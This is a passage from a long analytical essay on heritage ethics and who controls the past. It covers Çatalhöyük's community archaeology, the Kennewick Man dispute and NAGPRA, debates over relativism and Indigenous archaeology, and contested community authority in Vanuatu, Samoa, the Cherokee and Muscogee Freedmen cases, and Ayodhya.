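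That August, Tung organised an evening at the dig house with a tour, a talk about the human remains and a feast. Almost 200 people came, nearly the whole village. Atalay also planned weekly meetings in the villages and regular site tours for the workers, and she was prepared to end the collaboration if the community wanted. This would have given residents the power to end her project, though not the excavation.

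The Native American communities Atalay was working with at the same time had no such doubts about their knowledge of their own past. The villagers may have been more hesitant because the past being studied was not their own. They may also have learned from years of carrying baskets that interpretation was other people's job. In 2001, when the archaeologists explained their results before asking for comments, the villagers offered many.

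Two of Atalay's findings should make outsiders wary of guessing what a community wants. Other scholars had reported that rural Turks cared only about the Islamic past, but her interviewees were curious about the Neolithic too. The archaeologists worried that a planned museum and hotel would damage the local culture, but most residents were unconcerned and wanted the development.

*Ethnography, Engagement, Evaluations, and Endings* (Mickel, Filipowicz and Bennison-Chapman, 2020) looks back on 25 years of such work. It describes local people as integral to producing knowledge about the site, as workers, cooks, housekeepers, consultants on village life and collaborators on exhibits. However, none of these roles includes the power to overrule an archaeologist.

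### The narrator, the skeletons and the headscarf

Hodder's chapter "Mavili's Voice", in *Cosmopolitan Archaeologies* (Meskell, 2009), is one of the frankest accounts of who held power at Çatalhöyük. It describes three cases from the project.

The first concerns Mavili Tokyağsun, a village woman who worked in the dig house and narrated the Turkish version of the visitor centre's introductory video. In 2006 the Turkish bank Yapı Kredi, one of the project's sponsors, put on an exhibition about Çatalhöyük on a busy street in Istanbul and included the video. A few days before the opening, the bank's public relations department replaced her narration with one by someone from Istanbul. The bank said her accent was hard to understand, although visitors to the site had understood her without trouble. Hodder protested that the change would harm the project's relations with the village. The exhibition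 went ahead without her narration or a promised section on the local community.

Hodder suspected that the accent wasn't the bank's only reason. Konya is a stronghold of political Islam, and the secular elite of Istanbul feared its growing influence. But he had no direct evidence of the bank's motives, and snobbery or a wish for clear speech would explain the decision just as well. Neither Mavili nor Hodder, who directed the excavation, could stop it. Even in the original video, Mavili may have been reading someone else's words, since Hodder doesn't say that she wrote them.

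The second case began in the summer of 2007, when radiocarbon dates came back for some graves that the team had thought were Byzantine. The graves dated from the thirteenth to fifteenth centuries, and their construction and the position of the bodies pointed to Muslim burials, so the imam's reassurance the year before had been mistaken. The team had dug up about 64 of these burials over 15 years.

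The project proposed reburying the skeletons in the village cemetery and consulted the ministry, the regional governor and the village head. The villagers agreed immediately. They believed Küçükköy had once stood right beside the mound, so the dead might have been their own people. The strongest opposition came from within the team, mostly from educated Turks from Istanbul. They thought reburial would help the Islamists just before a national election, and that the bones should stay in the laboratory for future researchers. They also asked whether the project would then have to rebury the Byzantine dead in a Christian cemetery. Most of the foreign members favoured reburial, partly because of how archaeologists treat Indigenous remains in the United States and Australia.

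The decision was to rebury the skeletons, as the villagers wanted. But the project had raised the issue and proposed the solution, and the villagers got their way because the people in charge agreed with them. The project wrote to the authorities for permission, and also asked to study any Muslim skeletons it found in future before reburying them. The foreign archaeologists were a little disappointed that the various Turkish groups cared much less about the matter than they did.

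In the third case, the project sided with the state. It worked closely with Selcuk University in Konya, which followed government policy and forbade its students to wear the close-fitting headscarf known as the turban. The rule also applied to the university's students at the dig, even though the local women who worked there and most female visitors covered their hair. Hodder admitted that this made the project complicit in banning an expression of religious diversity.

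Hodder defended the rule anyway, because he feared that religious fundamentalists would restrict what people could learn about prehistory. When the project prepared schoolbooks for the region, its members heard that teachers would not use books that described evolution. That is worrying, but it is a weak reason to regulate archaeology students' head coverings. Hodder himself conceded that a woman could wear the turban and still teach evolution. His conclusion rests on a political judgement about Konya at the time, and the students who wanted to cover their hair had no say in it.

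### Negotiation and its limits

Hodder drew on these cases to argue against deciding in advance whether rights to heritage belong to individuals or to groups. The philosophers Kwame Anthony Appiah and Seyla Benhabib put individuals first, partly because cultures mix and people belong to several at once. The US law on returning Native American remains and the World Archaeological Congress's ethics code give weight to the cultural group. Hodder thought either rule, applied everywhere, would sometimes harm the people it was meant to help, so he preferred to negotiate each case in light of its history.

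Çatalhöyük offers some support for this. The project insisted on employing women even though some village elders objected. If the village had held a group right over the site and the elders had exercised it, Mavili might never have worked there. A purely individual right would have been little use for the 64 skeletons, because nobody could name a living descendant of any of them, so the villagers could speak for the dead only as a community.

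But negotiation among equals settled none of the three cases. The bank paid for the exhibition and did what it liked, the project initiated the reburial, and the university enforced the state's rule. Hodder recognised the problem, writing that open negotiation was an inadequate way to settle questions of restitution and group membership because the weaker parties may need someone powerful on their side. He criticised research funders, including the US National Science Foundation, for not requiring applicants to consider their impact on local people.

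Hodder also doubted that giving people a voice did much good by itself. Sadrettin Dural, a guard at the site who had left school at 12, wrote a book about his life and the excavation, and an American press published it in 2007 with the project's help. When Hodder asked him whether he could think independently after so much teaching from archaeologists, Dural replied, "I still produce ideas." The book brought him no material benefit, and in it he describes a life that had not gone the way he wanted.

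Hodder therefore wanted laws to protect minorities' rights to heritage, and perhaps an international court to enforce them. Such a court is hard to reconcile with his refusal to say whether the rights belong to individuals or groups. People negotiating can leave that question open, but a court has to know who is entitled to bring a case. If Mavili wanted to work at the dig and the elders wanted to keep her out, the judges would have to decide whether the right was hers or the village's.

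## What happens when a community's account conflicts with a scientific one?

The tribes of the Columbia River, in the north-western United States, said that a skeleton scientists wanted to study was their ancestor. Several scientists doubted this, and the dispute lasted from 1996 until the tribes buried him in 2017. The villagers of Küçükköy, by contrast, had no account of the Neolithic that could conflict with the archaeologists'.

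### A skeleton with two names

As Judge Ronald Gould recounts in *Bonnichsen v. United States* (2004), teenagers found a human skull near the riverbank at Kennewick, Washington, in July 1996. Anthropologists first thought the bones belonged to an early European settler because of the shape of the skull and face. Then they found a stone projectile point lodged in the hip, and its style was common in the region before Europeans arrived. A laboratory dated a fragment of hand bone to between 8,340 and 9,200 years ago.

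The skeleton, which scientists and reporters called Kennewick Man, was about 90 per cent complete. Researchers had fewer than twelve securely dated skulls older than 8,000 years from the United States. The tribes called him the Ancient One and asked for his immediate burial. They held that a body in the ground is "meant to stay there until the end of time", and that the spirits of the disturbed dead cannot rest until someone returns the remains to the earth.

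The Army Corps of Engineers, which manages the land, agreed with the tribes. In September it seized the bones shortly before they were to go to the Smithsonian Institution, and it halted a DNA test. Eight scientists sued in October.

The main evidence against the tribes' claim was the man's appearance. Government experts measured his skull, teeth and bones and found that he resembled no living population. Other comparisons put him closest to Polynesians and southern Asians. But the experts warned that he might be an ancestor of modern American Indians, and noted that he looked much like the few other North American skeletons of his age. If everyone on the continent looked different from modern American Indians 9,000 years ago, their descendants' appearance may have changed over time.

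In April 1998 the Army Corps of Engineers covered the site where Kennewick Man was found with about two million pounds of rubble and dirt, and planted 3,700 willows, dogwoods and cottonwoods on top. The Corps said it was controlling erosion, but the trial court suspected that it mainly wanted to stop anyone from finding more. Any tools still in the ground might have linked the man to living tribes, so the Corps may have buried evidence for the tribes' claim, which it favoured.

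### What NAGPRA lets a tribe decide

The tribes based their claim on the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA), which Congress passed in 1990. It applies to federal agencies and to museums that receive federal money. When someone finds Native American remains on federal land, control goes to the dead person's lineal descendants or, if nobody can identify any, to an affiliated tribe. Museums must also return remains and certain objects, such as grave goods and sacred objects, already in their collections to descendants or affiliated tribes that ask for them.

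Under the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA), a tribe that receives a skeleton may bury it at once or let scientists study it first, and it doesn't have to justify its choice to anyone. This right covers remains and objects, but not what others say about them. A museum that has returned a mask can still publish any account of what the mask was for, even if the tribe disputes it.

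To be affiliated with remains, a tribe must share a group identity with an identifiable earlier group, and the connection must be reasonably traceable through time. In the 1996 essay *Repatriation, power relations and the politics of the past*, Bray objects that this requirement treats peoples as fixed units. Missionaries and government officials drew many of the tribal boundaries that the law now relies on, and they often ignored how fluid Native societies had been. A tribe therefore has to prove its continuity in terms that the colonising state chose. The requirement is also harder to meet for older remains, regardless of who actually descends from whom.

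### Why the judges sided with the scientists

In 2000 the Secretary of the Interior declared the man Native American because of his age and where he was found, and awarded him to a coalition of the tribes. The trial judge, John Jelderks, overturned the award in *Bonnichsen v. United States* (2002). Two years later Gould and two colleagues on the appeal court upheld that decision, and the scientists could begin their studies.

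The appeal depended partly on the word "is" in NAGPRA, which defines remains as Native American if they belong or relate to a people or culture "that is indigenous" to the country. Gould read the present tense to mean that remains must have a significant relationship to a people that exists now. The government thought the definition should cover anyone who died in what is now the United States before Europeans arrived. Its lawyers conceded in court that, on their reading, even Adam and Eve would be Native American if someone found their remains in the United States, and Gould doubted that Congress had meant anything so broad.

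The law professor Paul Bender told the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs in his *Testimony* (2005) that the ruling wrongly limited NAGPRA. A proposal in Congress to change "is" to "is or was" failed. Gould's reading follows the grammar closely, but it makes the burden of proof very heavy for ancient remains. According to Kenneth Ames, one of the government's experts, the archaeological record was too patchy to show either continuity or a break before about 5000 BC. Without good evidence either way, the side with the burden of proof was bound to lose.

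The tribes had oral histories, which Daniel Boxberger, another government expert, called "highly suggestive of long-term establishment". Some could refer to ancient floods and volcanic eruptions, and they did not require newcomers to have displaced an older people. Gould replied that stories change as people retell them, that someone could have inferred a past flood from the landscape, and that the stories might have come from a different people. He found them "just not specific enough or reliable enough or relevant enough".

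These are sensible doubts about whether a story preserves an event from 9,000 years ago. But Gould scrutinized the skull measurements less. He cited the man's resemblance to Polynesians and southern Asians as evidence that no link to the tribes existed, even though the government's experts had warned that physical differences did not rule out ancestry.

### What the DNA could and could not settle

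Rasmussen, Sikora and colleagues (2015), in *The ancestry and affiliations of Kennewick Man*, finally recovered DNA from 200 milligrams of hand bone. The fragments averaged about 54 letters of genetic code, with enough to read each part of the genome about once. The team estimated that 2.5 per cent of the DNA was modern contamination, all of it European, which could not have made the man look more Native American than he was.

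The man's maternal and paternal lineages both occur almost exclusively among Native Americans today. His genome as a whole was closer to those of modern Native Americans than to those of any other people in the comparison, including Polynesians and the Ainu of Japan, whom earlier studies of his skull had suggested were his relatives.

The researchers also explained why people had misread the skull. Individuals within any population vary so much that comparing one skull with the averages of several populations can easily place it in the wrong one. When the researchers reanalysed a worldwide set of modern skulls, many from the Arikara, a tribe in North Dakota, came out closest to Polynesians. Because the method misclassifies Arikara skulls so often, it cannot show that Kennewick Man was unrelated to the tribes nearby.

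Five tribes had claimed the Ancient One, but only the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation had supplied DNA. The researchers tested whether two Colville members could descend from the man's population with no later mixing. A higher score meant stronger evidence against this. The two scored about 4 and 19, while two Athabascans from Canada and two Karitiana from Brazil all scored above 420. The test rejected unmixed descent for everyone, but only very weakly for the Colville. Their ancestors may have belonged to the man's population and later mixed with others, or belonged to a closely related population.

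This supported the tribes' claim that he was an ancestor of their people, at least in the broad sense that his population was ancestral, or nearly so, to some living Native Americans. It also showed that Native Americans had been on the continent for more than 8,000 years without being replaced by a different people. It did not show which tribe was most closely related to him, because the researchers had no data from the other four claimants and very little from tribes elsewhere in the United States. A genome also could not show what language he spoke, whether he would have recognised the tribes' ceremonies, or whether his spirit was at rest.

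Both sides can draw a lesson from this result. The tribes were right about his ancestry, several eminent scientists were wrong, and the judges gave the tribes' account too little weight. But if the Corps had buried him in 1996, nobody would have sequenced his genome, and the story of a lost Polynesian-like people might still be circulating. The tribes could fairly answer that they never asked for a test, and that their ancestor spent 20 years in storage so that scientists could correct their own mistake.

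The result is also some evidence that oral histories deserve more weight than Gould gave them, but one success doesn't show that they are generally reliable over such a long time. Trigger's *Foreword* to a 1997 collection on Indigenous archaeology mentions arguments that Dene and Gitksan traditions may preserve events from as long as 10,000 years ago. He warns that peoples record history in different ways, some much easier for an outsider to decode than others. A scholar has to know a tradition well before deciding what it is evidence for.

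### Truth, publication and control

In 2016 the Corps accepted that the man was Native American. That December Congress passed a law ordering his return, but it did not change the general definition that Gould had interpreted. In February 2017 more than 200 members of the five tribes buried him at a place they have kept secret.

The people arguing about the Ancient One often treated three questions as one: whether he was the tribes' ancestor, who should control his bones, and who could publish an account of him. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Congress could have given the bones to the tribes even if the DNA had shown no relationship, on the principle that the people who live in a place should care for its dead. Proof of ancestry would not have obliged the tribes to bury him, since some families give a relative's body to a medical school.

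The return also gave the tribes no control over publication. A scientist who still prefers the skull evidence can publish a book arguing that the man was not Native American. Geneticists can criticise the book, and a tribal historian can do so without having to reveal evidence the tribe wants to keep private.

Control over human remains affects the search for truth, because nobody can take new samples from a skeleton in a secret grave. If geneticists develop a much better method in 2040, they will have only the existing data to work with. Whoever decides what happens to the remains therefore decides which future accounts anyone can check, even without any power over what people write.

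### The 2024 rules and what followed

The Interior Department gave tribes more of this control in new NAGPRA regulations, which took effect in January 2024. Many museums had kept remains for decades by classing them as "culturally unidentifiable". The new rules abolished that category and gave museums five years to consult tribes and update their inventories. They also required museums and agencies to defer to the traditional knowledge of descendants and tribes, and defined that knowledge as expert opinion.

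If a museum has a skeleton with few records and a tribe's elders explain how their people came to live in the valley where a collector dug it up, the museum can no longer dismiss their explanation just because it is oral. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who should receive the skeleton, because someone has to decide even when the evidence is thin, and mistakenly giving the bones to the tribe seems less harmful than leaving them in a box. But the rule doesn't justify presenting the elders' explanation as established history in a textbook, which can describe the evidence as uncertain without settling the question.

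The rules went further by requiring museums to obtain free, prior and informed consent before exhibiting, studying or giving anyone access to Native American remains or the cultural items that NAGPRA covers. This means agreement given without pressure, before the action begins, and with knowledge of what it involves. A curator who wants to take a sample from a bone, for example, must ask first and may be refused.

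In January 2024 the American Museum of Natural History in New York closed its halls on the Eastern Woodlands and the Great Plains, and the Field Museum in Chicago covered several display cases while it sought consent. Visitors could no longer see those displays, which is a real loss. But many museums had been slow to ask tribes about their collections in the 34 years since NAGPRA became law, so they bear some of the blame for the hurried closures.

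Returns continued in 2026. *Speed Art Museum Returns 24 Native Artifacts to Oklahoma Tribes* (Lee, August 2026) reported that the museum, in Louisville, Kentucky, was sending home objects that included a turtle amulet and a Cheyenne cradle board. Artdaily's *Tribal art repatriations*, written by an art-market firm, describes a September 2026 federal notice that allowed the Virginia Museum of Fine Arts to transfer a headdress frontlet, a raven rattle and a grease dish from 23 October onward, subject to the claims process. Some institutions were still slow. According to Maui Now's *Schatz presses Museums and Universities to quickly return Native ancestral remains* (2026), a senator from Hawaii had renewed his calls for 15 museums and universities to meet their obligations.

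Tribes also faced setbacks outside museums. NAGPRA covers remains and objects, while the National Historic Preservation Act covers projects that might damage historic places. Bartoo-Smith (2026), in *National Congress of American Indians urges tribes to advocate against proposed changes*, reported that revised rules under the preservation act would make consulting tribes about development on their ancestral lands optional. A tribe could then still have the right to reclaim a skeleton from a museum but no guarantee of being consulted before a developer builds over the graves.

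Archaeologists were also still going to court. Law360's *Archaeologists Win Bid To Halt Transfer Of Native Artifacts* reports that a federal judge in Wyoming temporarily stopped the Interior Department from moving six collections of Indigenous artefacts out of the government's control, because the judge thought the transfer would cause irreparable harm. Like the scientists who sued over the Ancient One, the archaeologists won a delay by arguing that a handover would be hard to reverse.

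### If no account is better grounded

The DNA study helped the tribes because people on both sides could accept that some accounts of the man's ancestry fitted the evidence better than others. Some archaeologists had doubted that anyone could rank accounts this way. Hodder argued in 1984 that evidence offers no neutral basis for choosing between coherent accounts, and Bray wrote that archaeologists must accept that other stories about the significance of the past "may be equally legitimate".

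In *Indigenous Archaeology in the Postmodern World*, the opening chapter of the collection for which Trigger wrote his foreword, Nicholas and Andrews describe anthropologists as championing the idea that people can know the universe while also treating the different realities of other cultures as equally valid. They ask whether oral history, folk medicine and science are equally valuable, and call the question difficult.

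The objection to relativism is that anyone who thinks no account is better grounded than another cannot reject a false one. For example, Joseph Siofele told the appeal court that the skeleton known as the Ancient One was Polynesian, that he was its descendant, and that it belonged to him. The tribes' lawyers could reply that the evidence for this was poor, but a relativist would have to choose between Siofele and the tribes on some other basis, such as numbers, political influence or sympathy.

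Trigger thought that rejecting the scientific method was much more dangerous than accepting one mistaken claim, because it leaves people with no means of refuting fascists, racists and "Indian-haters". For example, many of the settlers who said a vanished people had built the mounds were sincere, and Cyrus Thomas could reject their story only because he gave more weight to what his teams found in the mounds than to the settlers' sincerity.

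On a more charitable reading, Bray calls a story legitimate to mean only that people are entitled to tell it and that it matters to them, even if it is false. She also warned that treating Native people as specially qualified to describe their own past encourages a romantic nationalism, and she wanted people to present different interpretations for discussion. This is close to the moderate version of Hodder's position. But she also described archaeology as a kind of "fiction", which makes it harder to explain why anyone in such a discussion should ever admit to being wrong.

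Trigger accepted that one event can have several sound histories. A trader and a trapper could give very different accounts of the same fur-trading post, and a historian might combine them into a fuller one. This works when the accounts describe different parts or meanings of what happened, but not when they contradict each other, as they do on whether the Ancient One's people were related to living tribes.

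Trigger also thought that archaeologists should criticise Indigenous beliefs about history as freely as they criticise settlers' myths. His hardest example was the evidence that the ancestors of Native Americans came from Siberia, which some Native people resent because it seems to make them immigrants like everyone else. He thought archaeologists should report it anyway and leave people free to decide what to believe. A tribe's cultural centre could present the traditional history and leave out the archaeologists' version.

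Trigger held that Native people have a pre-eminent moral right to be the custodians of their heritage, but that this gives no government, Native or otherwise, the power to determine how others interpret it. On this view, the tribes could bury the Ancient One without asking any scientist, but scientists would not need their permission to write about Siberia.

### McGhee's criticism and the replies

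In 2008 the Canadian archaeologist Robert McGhee made a similar criticism of the whole field of Indigenous archaeology, which Nicholas and Andrews had defined as archaeology done with, for and by Indigenous peoples. He argued in *Aboriginalism and the Problems of Indigenous Archaeology* that its supporters relied on "Aboriginalism", his term for the belief that Indigenous peoples share an unchanging nature. He traced this belief to the old idea of Primitive Man and thought Indigenous and Western scholars had encouraged each other in it on the basis of anecdotes.

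He supported partnerships with Indigenous communities but worried that if archaeologists shared theoretical authority, archaeology would lose the scientific qualities that made it "a particularly powerful narrator of the past". He also rejected special rights based on ethnicity and thought that Indigenous archaeology belonged in a separate field of Aboriginal studies.

*The Premise and Promise of Indigenous Archaeology* (Colwell-Chanthaphonh, Ferguson and colleagues, 2010) replied that he had mistaken a wide range of practices for a single doctrine. It admitted that some supporters generalise about Indigenous people, but denied that the field depends on an inborn Native outlook. Its best example was Arthur Parker, who was of Seneca descent and became the first Native American professional archaeologist in the early 1900s. Parker secretly bought sacred objects and dug up burials despite Iroquois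 protests. When Iroquois leaders and government agents kept him off the reservations, he dug on private land. His ancestry did not make his work respectful, and the paper concluded that the field has to change how archaeologists work as well as whom it employs.

In *The Value and Diversity of Indigenous Archaeology* (2010), Silliman agreed that McGhee had oversimplified and argued that community approaches had improved archaeology's methods and interpretations.

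Colwell-Chanthaphonh and colleagues had a strong answer on special rights. Federally recognised tribes in the United States and First Nations in Canada are political bodies with treaties and long-standing legal relationships with the state. When a tribe decides what happens to a site on its land, it is acting more like a government than like an ethnic group asking for a favour. This justifies much of the control that NAGPRA gives. But the argument doesn't cover communities that the state has never recognised, and it has little bearing on whether a tribe's account of the site is true.

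McGhee had also objected to a suggestion by Nicholas, who co-wrote the reply, that archaeologists should accept limits on sharing data and delays in publication so that a community could benefit from the results first. The reply explained that Nicholas had been writing about DNA studies, and pointed out that many archaeologists work for companies and government agencies whose contracts restrict access to data. The reply can fairly complain that McGhee ignored these contracts. But someone who thinks that evidence should be public could object to both practices, and a two-year delay is much easier to defend than a power to suppress an unwelcome result permanently. The Colville might reasonably have asked to read the DNA study before everyone else, but if they had been able to cancel it after seeing the result, nobody could have trusted the favorable result that was published.

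The reply deals with relativism in one sentence: "Giving equal consideration is categorically different from giving equal weight". A scholar who gives an oral history equal consideration studies it as carefully as the excavation report, learns how the people who tell it pass it on, and then decides how much it shows. Gould arguably owed the Columbia River tribes this much, since he needed to ask the same hard questions about the skull. The reply offers no rule for cases where the two accounts still conflict after such study. It says that archaeologists can't always reach tidy conclusions. That is true, but the scholar should still say which account the evidence favours, and how strongly.

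### More standpoints, better tests

The reply to the charge of relativism also draws on the philosopher Alison Wylie, Chapman's co-author, who argued in 2008 that inviting other people into research can make it more objective. She concluded from the influence of social position that researchers need critics whose positions differ from their own, whereas relativists had concluded that no account could be better grounded than another.

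Wylie starts from the fact that people who share a training tend to share its blind spots. Specialists who all learned to classify skulls in the same way may argue for years about which population a skull resembles without asking whether one skull can show ancestry at all. Outsiders may have reasons to ask. The tribes knew that earlier anthropologists had collected Native skulls and used them to rank races, so they had less reason to trust the method. Wylie thinks researchers have a duty to seek out such outsiders, both to fill gaps in their knowledge and to get a critical view of how they produce it. She bases this duty on the norms of science itself, in addition to any moral obligation to descendants.

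Suspicion from people outside a profession gives researchers a reason to run a test, though the test may show that the outsiders are wrong. The Goddess visitors at Çatalhöyük had this kind of influence. Researchers can act on such suspicion without assuming that outsiders are always right, and Wylie has elsewhere rejected the idea that disadvantaged people automatically know better.

The history of the Ancient One fits Wylie's argument fairly well, though the tribes were not the only ones with doubts. The government's own experts had warned against reading too much into the skull, and geneticists settled the matter. Her argument supports giving communities an early and serious voice in research. It gives much less support to a power to refuse research, since a critic who can prevent a test may prevent the discovery of an error, including the critic's own. People who support the consent rule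 of 2024 usually give other reasons, such as the dignity of the dead and the long history of collectors robbing Native graves.

Consent may nevertheless help research in the long run. Rasmussen and colleagues could compare the Ancient One with a claimant tribe only because living Colville people had chosen to give them DNA. The other four tribes had supplied none. Geneticists who override a community's wishes about its dead may get one genome, but then find that no living person will give them DNA to compare it with.

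## Who speaks for a community, and who counts as one?

Anyone who wants a community's consent has to ask a particular person or body. The US law on Native American remains specifies lineal descendants and recognised tribes, but no such law covers most heritage. An outsider might ask an elected government, elders or other customary custodians, a heritage body such as a national museum, or individual members. Their answers often differ, and whoever is given the right to decide can use it to exclude the others.

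### One ritual, many owners

On the Pacific island of Pentecost, in Vanuatu, men build a high tower around the time of the yam harvest and jump off it with vines tied to their ankles. Forsyth (2012), in *Lifting the Lid on "The Community"*, uses this ritual, the *nagol* or land dive, to examine who controls a tradition. Tourists pay well to see the dive. In early 2011 Telkon Watas, who chaired a council of chiefs, told travel agents that there would be only four dives for tourists that year, although the local tourism body had planned 26. He called the larger number a "prostitution" of tradition and said his council was the dive's sole owner under custom.

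An outsider who deferred to customary custodians would have backed him. But Forsyth quotes an anthropologist with over a decade's experience of the area, who said that Watas had revived the dive on the accessible west coast in the 1970s to attract tourists, and had taken most of the benefit while the performers got little. This is one man's opinion from an email list, and Watas may also have cared about the tradition. The travel agents could hardly have learned any of this from his letter.

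The president of the South Pentecost Tourism Association rejected Watas's claim and thought the association should be in charge. A few people said they owned the "copyright" to the dive, and at least one tried to register his name. Many people elsewhere in Vanuatu regard the dive as partly theirs, and in 1995 the prime minister protested that commercial bungee jumping was a misappropriation of it.

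Vanuatu's Copyright Act gives control to the "custom owners" but doesn't define them. If people disagree about who the owners are, either of two national councils may go to court as if it were the owner, and neither has to act in the interests of South Pentecost. A national body can therefore take a tradition away from the people who perform it, though it can also protect them from their own leaders. In 2006 the Vanuatu Cultural Centre suspended commercial filming of the land dive, partly so that the income would benefit local communities, and the anthropologist saw this as largely a response to Watas's mismanagement.

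Forsyth also studied *tatau*, traditional Samoan tattooing. Two families of tattooers trace their craft to twin goddesses who gave their ancestors a basket of tattooing combs, though they disagree about which family received the combs first. One tattooer says the gift was to the families, not to all Samoans. The opposing view, posted on a Facebook page, is that all Samoans are "co-owners".

The custodians of Samoan tattooing are generally more relaxed than the public about sharing it with foreigners. Some tattoo foreigners, and some have even given foreigners the title that allows them to tattoo others. Many other Samoans think this is destroying the culture. Under the laws that Pacific governments were drafting, the knowledge holders would own the practice as a group, and anyone who wanted to use it in a new way would need the consent of all the others. Forsyth points out that the most conservative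 holder would then decide which new uses were allowed.

Asking individuals would be simpler, but an individual can give away what belongs to a group. Nicholas and Wylie (2012), in *Do Not Do Unto Others*, describe museums buying objects from sellers who had no right to sell them, because the objects belonged to the group and the group had not agreed. The Zuni of New Mexico go further and hold that anything made from Zuni religious knowledge belongs to the Zuni people, even a war god figure that an American ethnographer may have carved himself. On that view, no single Zuni could have given him permission to keep it.

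### The Cherokee Freedmen

An elected government seems the best candidate to speak for a community because the community's members can vote it out, but someone first has to decide who the members are.

Before the American Civil War, some Cherokees owned Black slaves. The Cherokee Nation's laws forbade slaves to own horses or firearms and forbade anyone to teach them to read. As Judge Thomas Hogan recounts in *Cherokee Nation v. Nash* (2017), the Nation promised in an 1866 treaty with the United States that slavery would never again exist there. The treaty also gave the former slaves, known as Freedmen, and their descendants "all the rights of native Cherokees".

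Around 1900, the federal Dawes Commission listed the Cherokee Nation's citizens so that the government could divide up their land. It put most people of African descent on a separate Freedmen roll, even if they also had Cherokee ancestors. Sturm's *Race, Sovereignty, and Civil Rights* describes how this affected Bernice Riggs after the tribal council decided in 1983 that citizens must descend from someone on the "Cherokee by blood" roll. Riggs proved to a tribal court that she descended from a Cherokee who had served in the Civil War, but he had died before the commission finished its work, and it had listed his descendants as Freedmen. The court refused her citizenship because the Nation's own rule now relied on the commission's rolls, even where they were mistaken.

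In 2006 the Nation's highest court struck down the blood rule. Opponents of the ruling petitioned for a special election, held in March 2007, and 76 per cent of the 8,743 voters chose to write the rule into the constitution. About 6,600 people, in a nation of nearly 270,000, had voted to exclude some 2,800 Freedmen.

Much of the campaign was about history. The principal chief, Chad Smith, reported that many Cherokees thought the Freedmen had done nothing for the tribe in a hundred years, and that the plots of land given to the Freedmen's ancestors had been reparations for slavery. A former deputy chief wrote in a newspaper advertisement that Freedmen had no Indian blood, since the Dawes Commission would otherwise have put them on the other roll.

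The Freedmen replied by naming six of their people who had sat on the Cherokee National Council between 1875 and 1895. They also described church services in Cherokee and a ceremonial ground they had maintained until about forty years earlier. The documents support them on the main points. Every citizen on the rolls received land, so the plots were not reparations, and Riggs's case shows that being on the Freedmen roll did not prove a person had no Cherokee ancestors.

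In 2007, then, an outsider who deferred to the elected Cherokee government on Cherokee history would have repeated an account that was unfair to some of the people it described. The National History Museum in Tahlequah had nothing about the Freedmen on its walls until 2022, according to History News Network's *Cherokee Nation Opens Exhibition on Slavery*.

The Nation had meanwhile agreed, by a council vote of 17 to 0, to let a federal court interpret the treaty. It argued that its own constitution had made the Freedmen citizens, so its voters could amend it to end their citizenship. Hogan ruled that the treaty gave the Freedmen their own right to citizenship, which no amendment could take away. In 2021 the Nation's Supreme Court went further. *In re Effect of Cherokee Nation v. Nash*, an opinion by Justice Shawna Baker, declared the words "by blood" void from the beginning and ordered the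 Nation to remove them from all its laws.

In *Who gets Cherokee citizenship has long been a struggle*, Kushner disagrees with people who see the change only as a victory over racism. He describes a long contest over whether Cherokees or US officials decide who is Cherokee, and writes that the United States forced the 1866 treaty on the Nation. The Nation did face federal pressure. A member of Congress proposed cutting all relations with it, and in 2011 the housing department suspended $33 million of its funding. Baker warned that breaking the treaty could put federal money at risk. She also refused to hear three councillors who wanted to oppose the change, saying they lacked standing, so nobody argued the other side.

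But Hogan found that neither Cherokee delegation in Washington had objected to the clause on the Freedmen, although both fought hard over other clauses. Cherokee judges also made the 2021 decision unanimously. Kushner's argument shows why outsiders should be slow to impose a definition of membership, but not that a nation may break its promise to people it once enslaved.

The Nation has since brought the exhibition back, and its page for *We Are Cherokee* describes it as honouring the Freedmen's right "to tell their own history". According to *Anadisgoi*, the Nation's news site, the Nation is also collecting more material from Freedmen families, so they can now contribute to its account of their history as well as vote. But citizenship still depends on having an ancestor on a Dawes roll, according to a University of Illinois timeline, so what the commission's clerks recorded still decides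 some cases.

The neighbouring Muscogee (Creek) Nation has not settled the question. In July 2025 its highest court held that the nation's "by blood" rule violated a similar treaty, as JURIST's *Muscogee top court rules descendants of formerly enslaved people eligible* (2025) reports. Principal Chief David Hill then stopped the citizenship board from issuing cards. Two descendants whom the court had found eligible sued him in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Black members of Oklahoma Native American tribe file federal lawsuit* (2026). Hill has asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that only a constitutional amendment can make them citizens, according to Law360's *Muscogee Chief Says Court Can't Grant Freedmen Citizenship*. An outsider asking whether these two people belong to the nation would therefore get different answers from its highest court and its chief.

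### Ayodhya

Hindus make up about four-fifths of India's population, and Hindu nationalist politicians often describe them as a native people whom Muslim invaders wronged. The best-known example concerns the Babri Masjid, a sixteenth-century mosque in the northern town of Ayodhya. Many Hindus believed it stood on the ruins of a temple marking the birthplace of the god Ram, and in 1992 a crowd of activists tore the mosque down.

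The activists' claim is much like one a colonised people might make. In both, conquerors destroyed a sacred place and built their own on top of it, and the descendants of the conquered now ask for it back. If a community's own account of its past were enough to establish such a claim, the activists' account would have established theirs.

A court in Allahabad ordered the Archaeological Survey of India, a government agency, to dig at the site and look for a temple. The Polis Project's *Bureaucratic Archaeology* quotes a critic who called the premise unscientific, because this was a property dispute and the court had no need to involve archaeologists. After six months of digging in 2003, the agency reported remains of a temple, which *Ayodhya Update* (Charan 2003) dates to the tenth century. Its evidence included a 50-metre wall, supposed pillar bases and carved stones.

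SAHMAT, an arts organisation in Delhi, disputed all three in its *Statement on ASI report on Ayodhya Excavation*. It said the carved stones came from loose debris, so they could have been brought from another building at almost any time, whereas a stone sealed under an old floor must be at least as old as the floor. The excavators had found only a western wall. Indian mosques have their main wall on the west, towards Mecca, so SAHMAT thought the wall had belonged to an earlier mosque and asked where the temple's other walls were. On the pillar bases, it pointed out that observers had objected during the dig to how the agency's archaeologists were excavating.

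Varma and Menon, two archaeologists who had watched much of the excavation, made more serious charges. In *Was there a temple under the Babri Masjid*, they accuse the agency of assuming from the start that there was a temple and selectively altering the evidence to fit. Varma told HuffPost India, in *There Is No Evidence Of A Temple Under The Babri Masjid* (2018), that the remains were those of older mosques. The two had attended on behalf of the Sunni Waqf Board, the main Muslim party to the lawsuit, so they had an interest in the result. The agency belonged to a state with a Hindu nationalist government, so its independence was open to question too. The objection about the debris is sound regardless of who makes it. The wall is harder to interpret, and a long western wall is weak evidence for a temple by itself.

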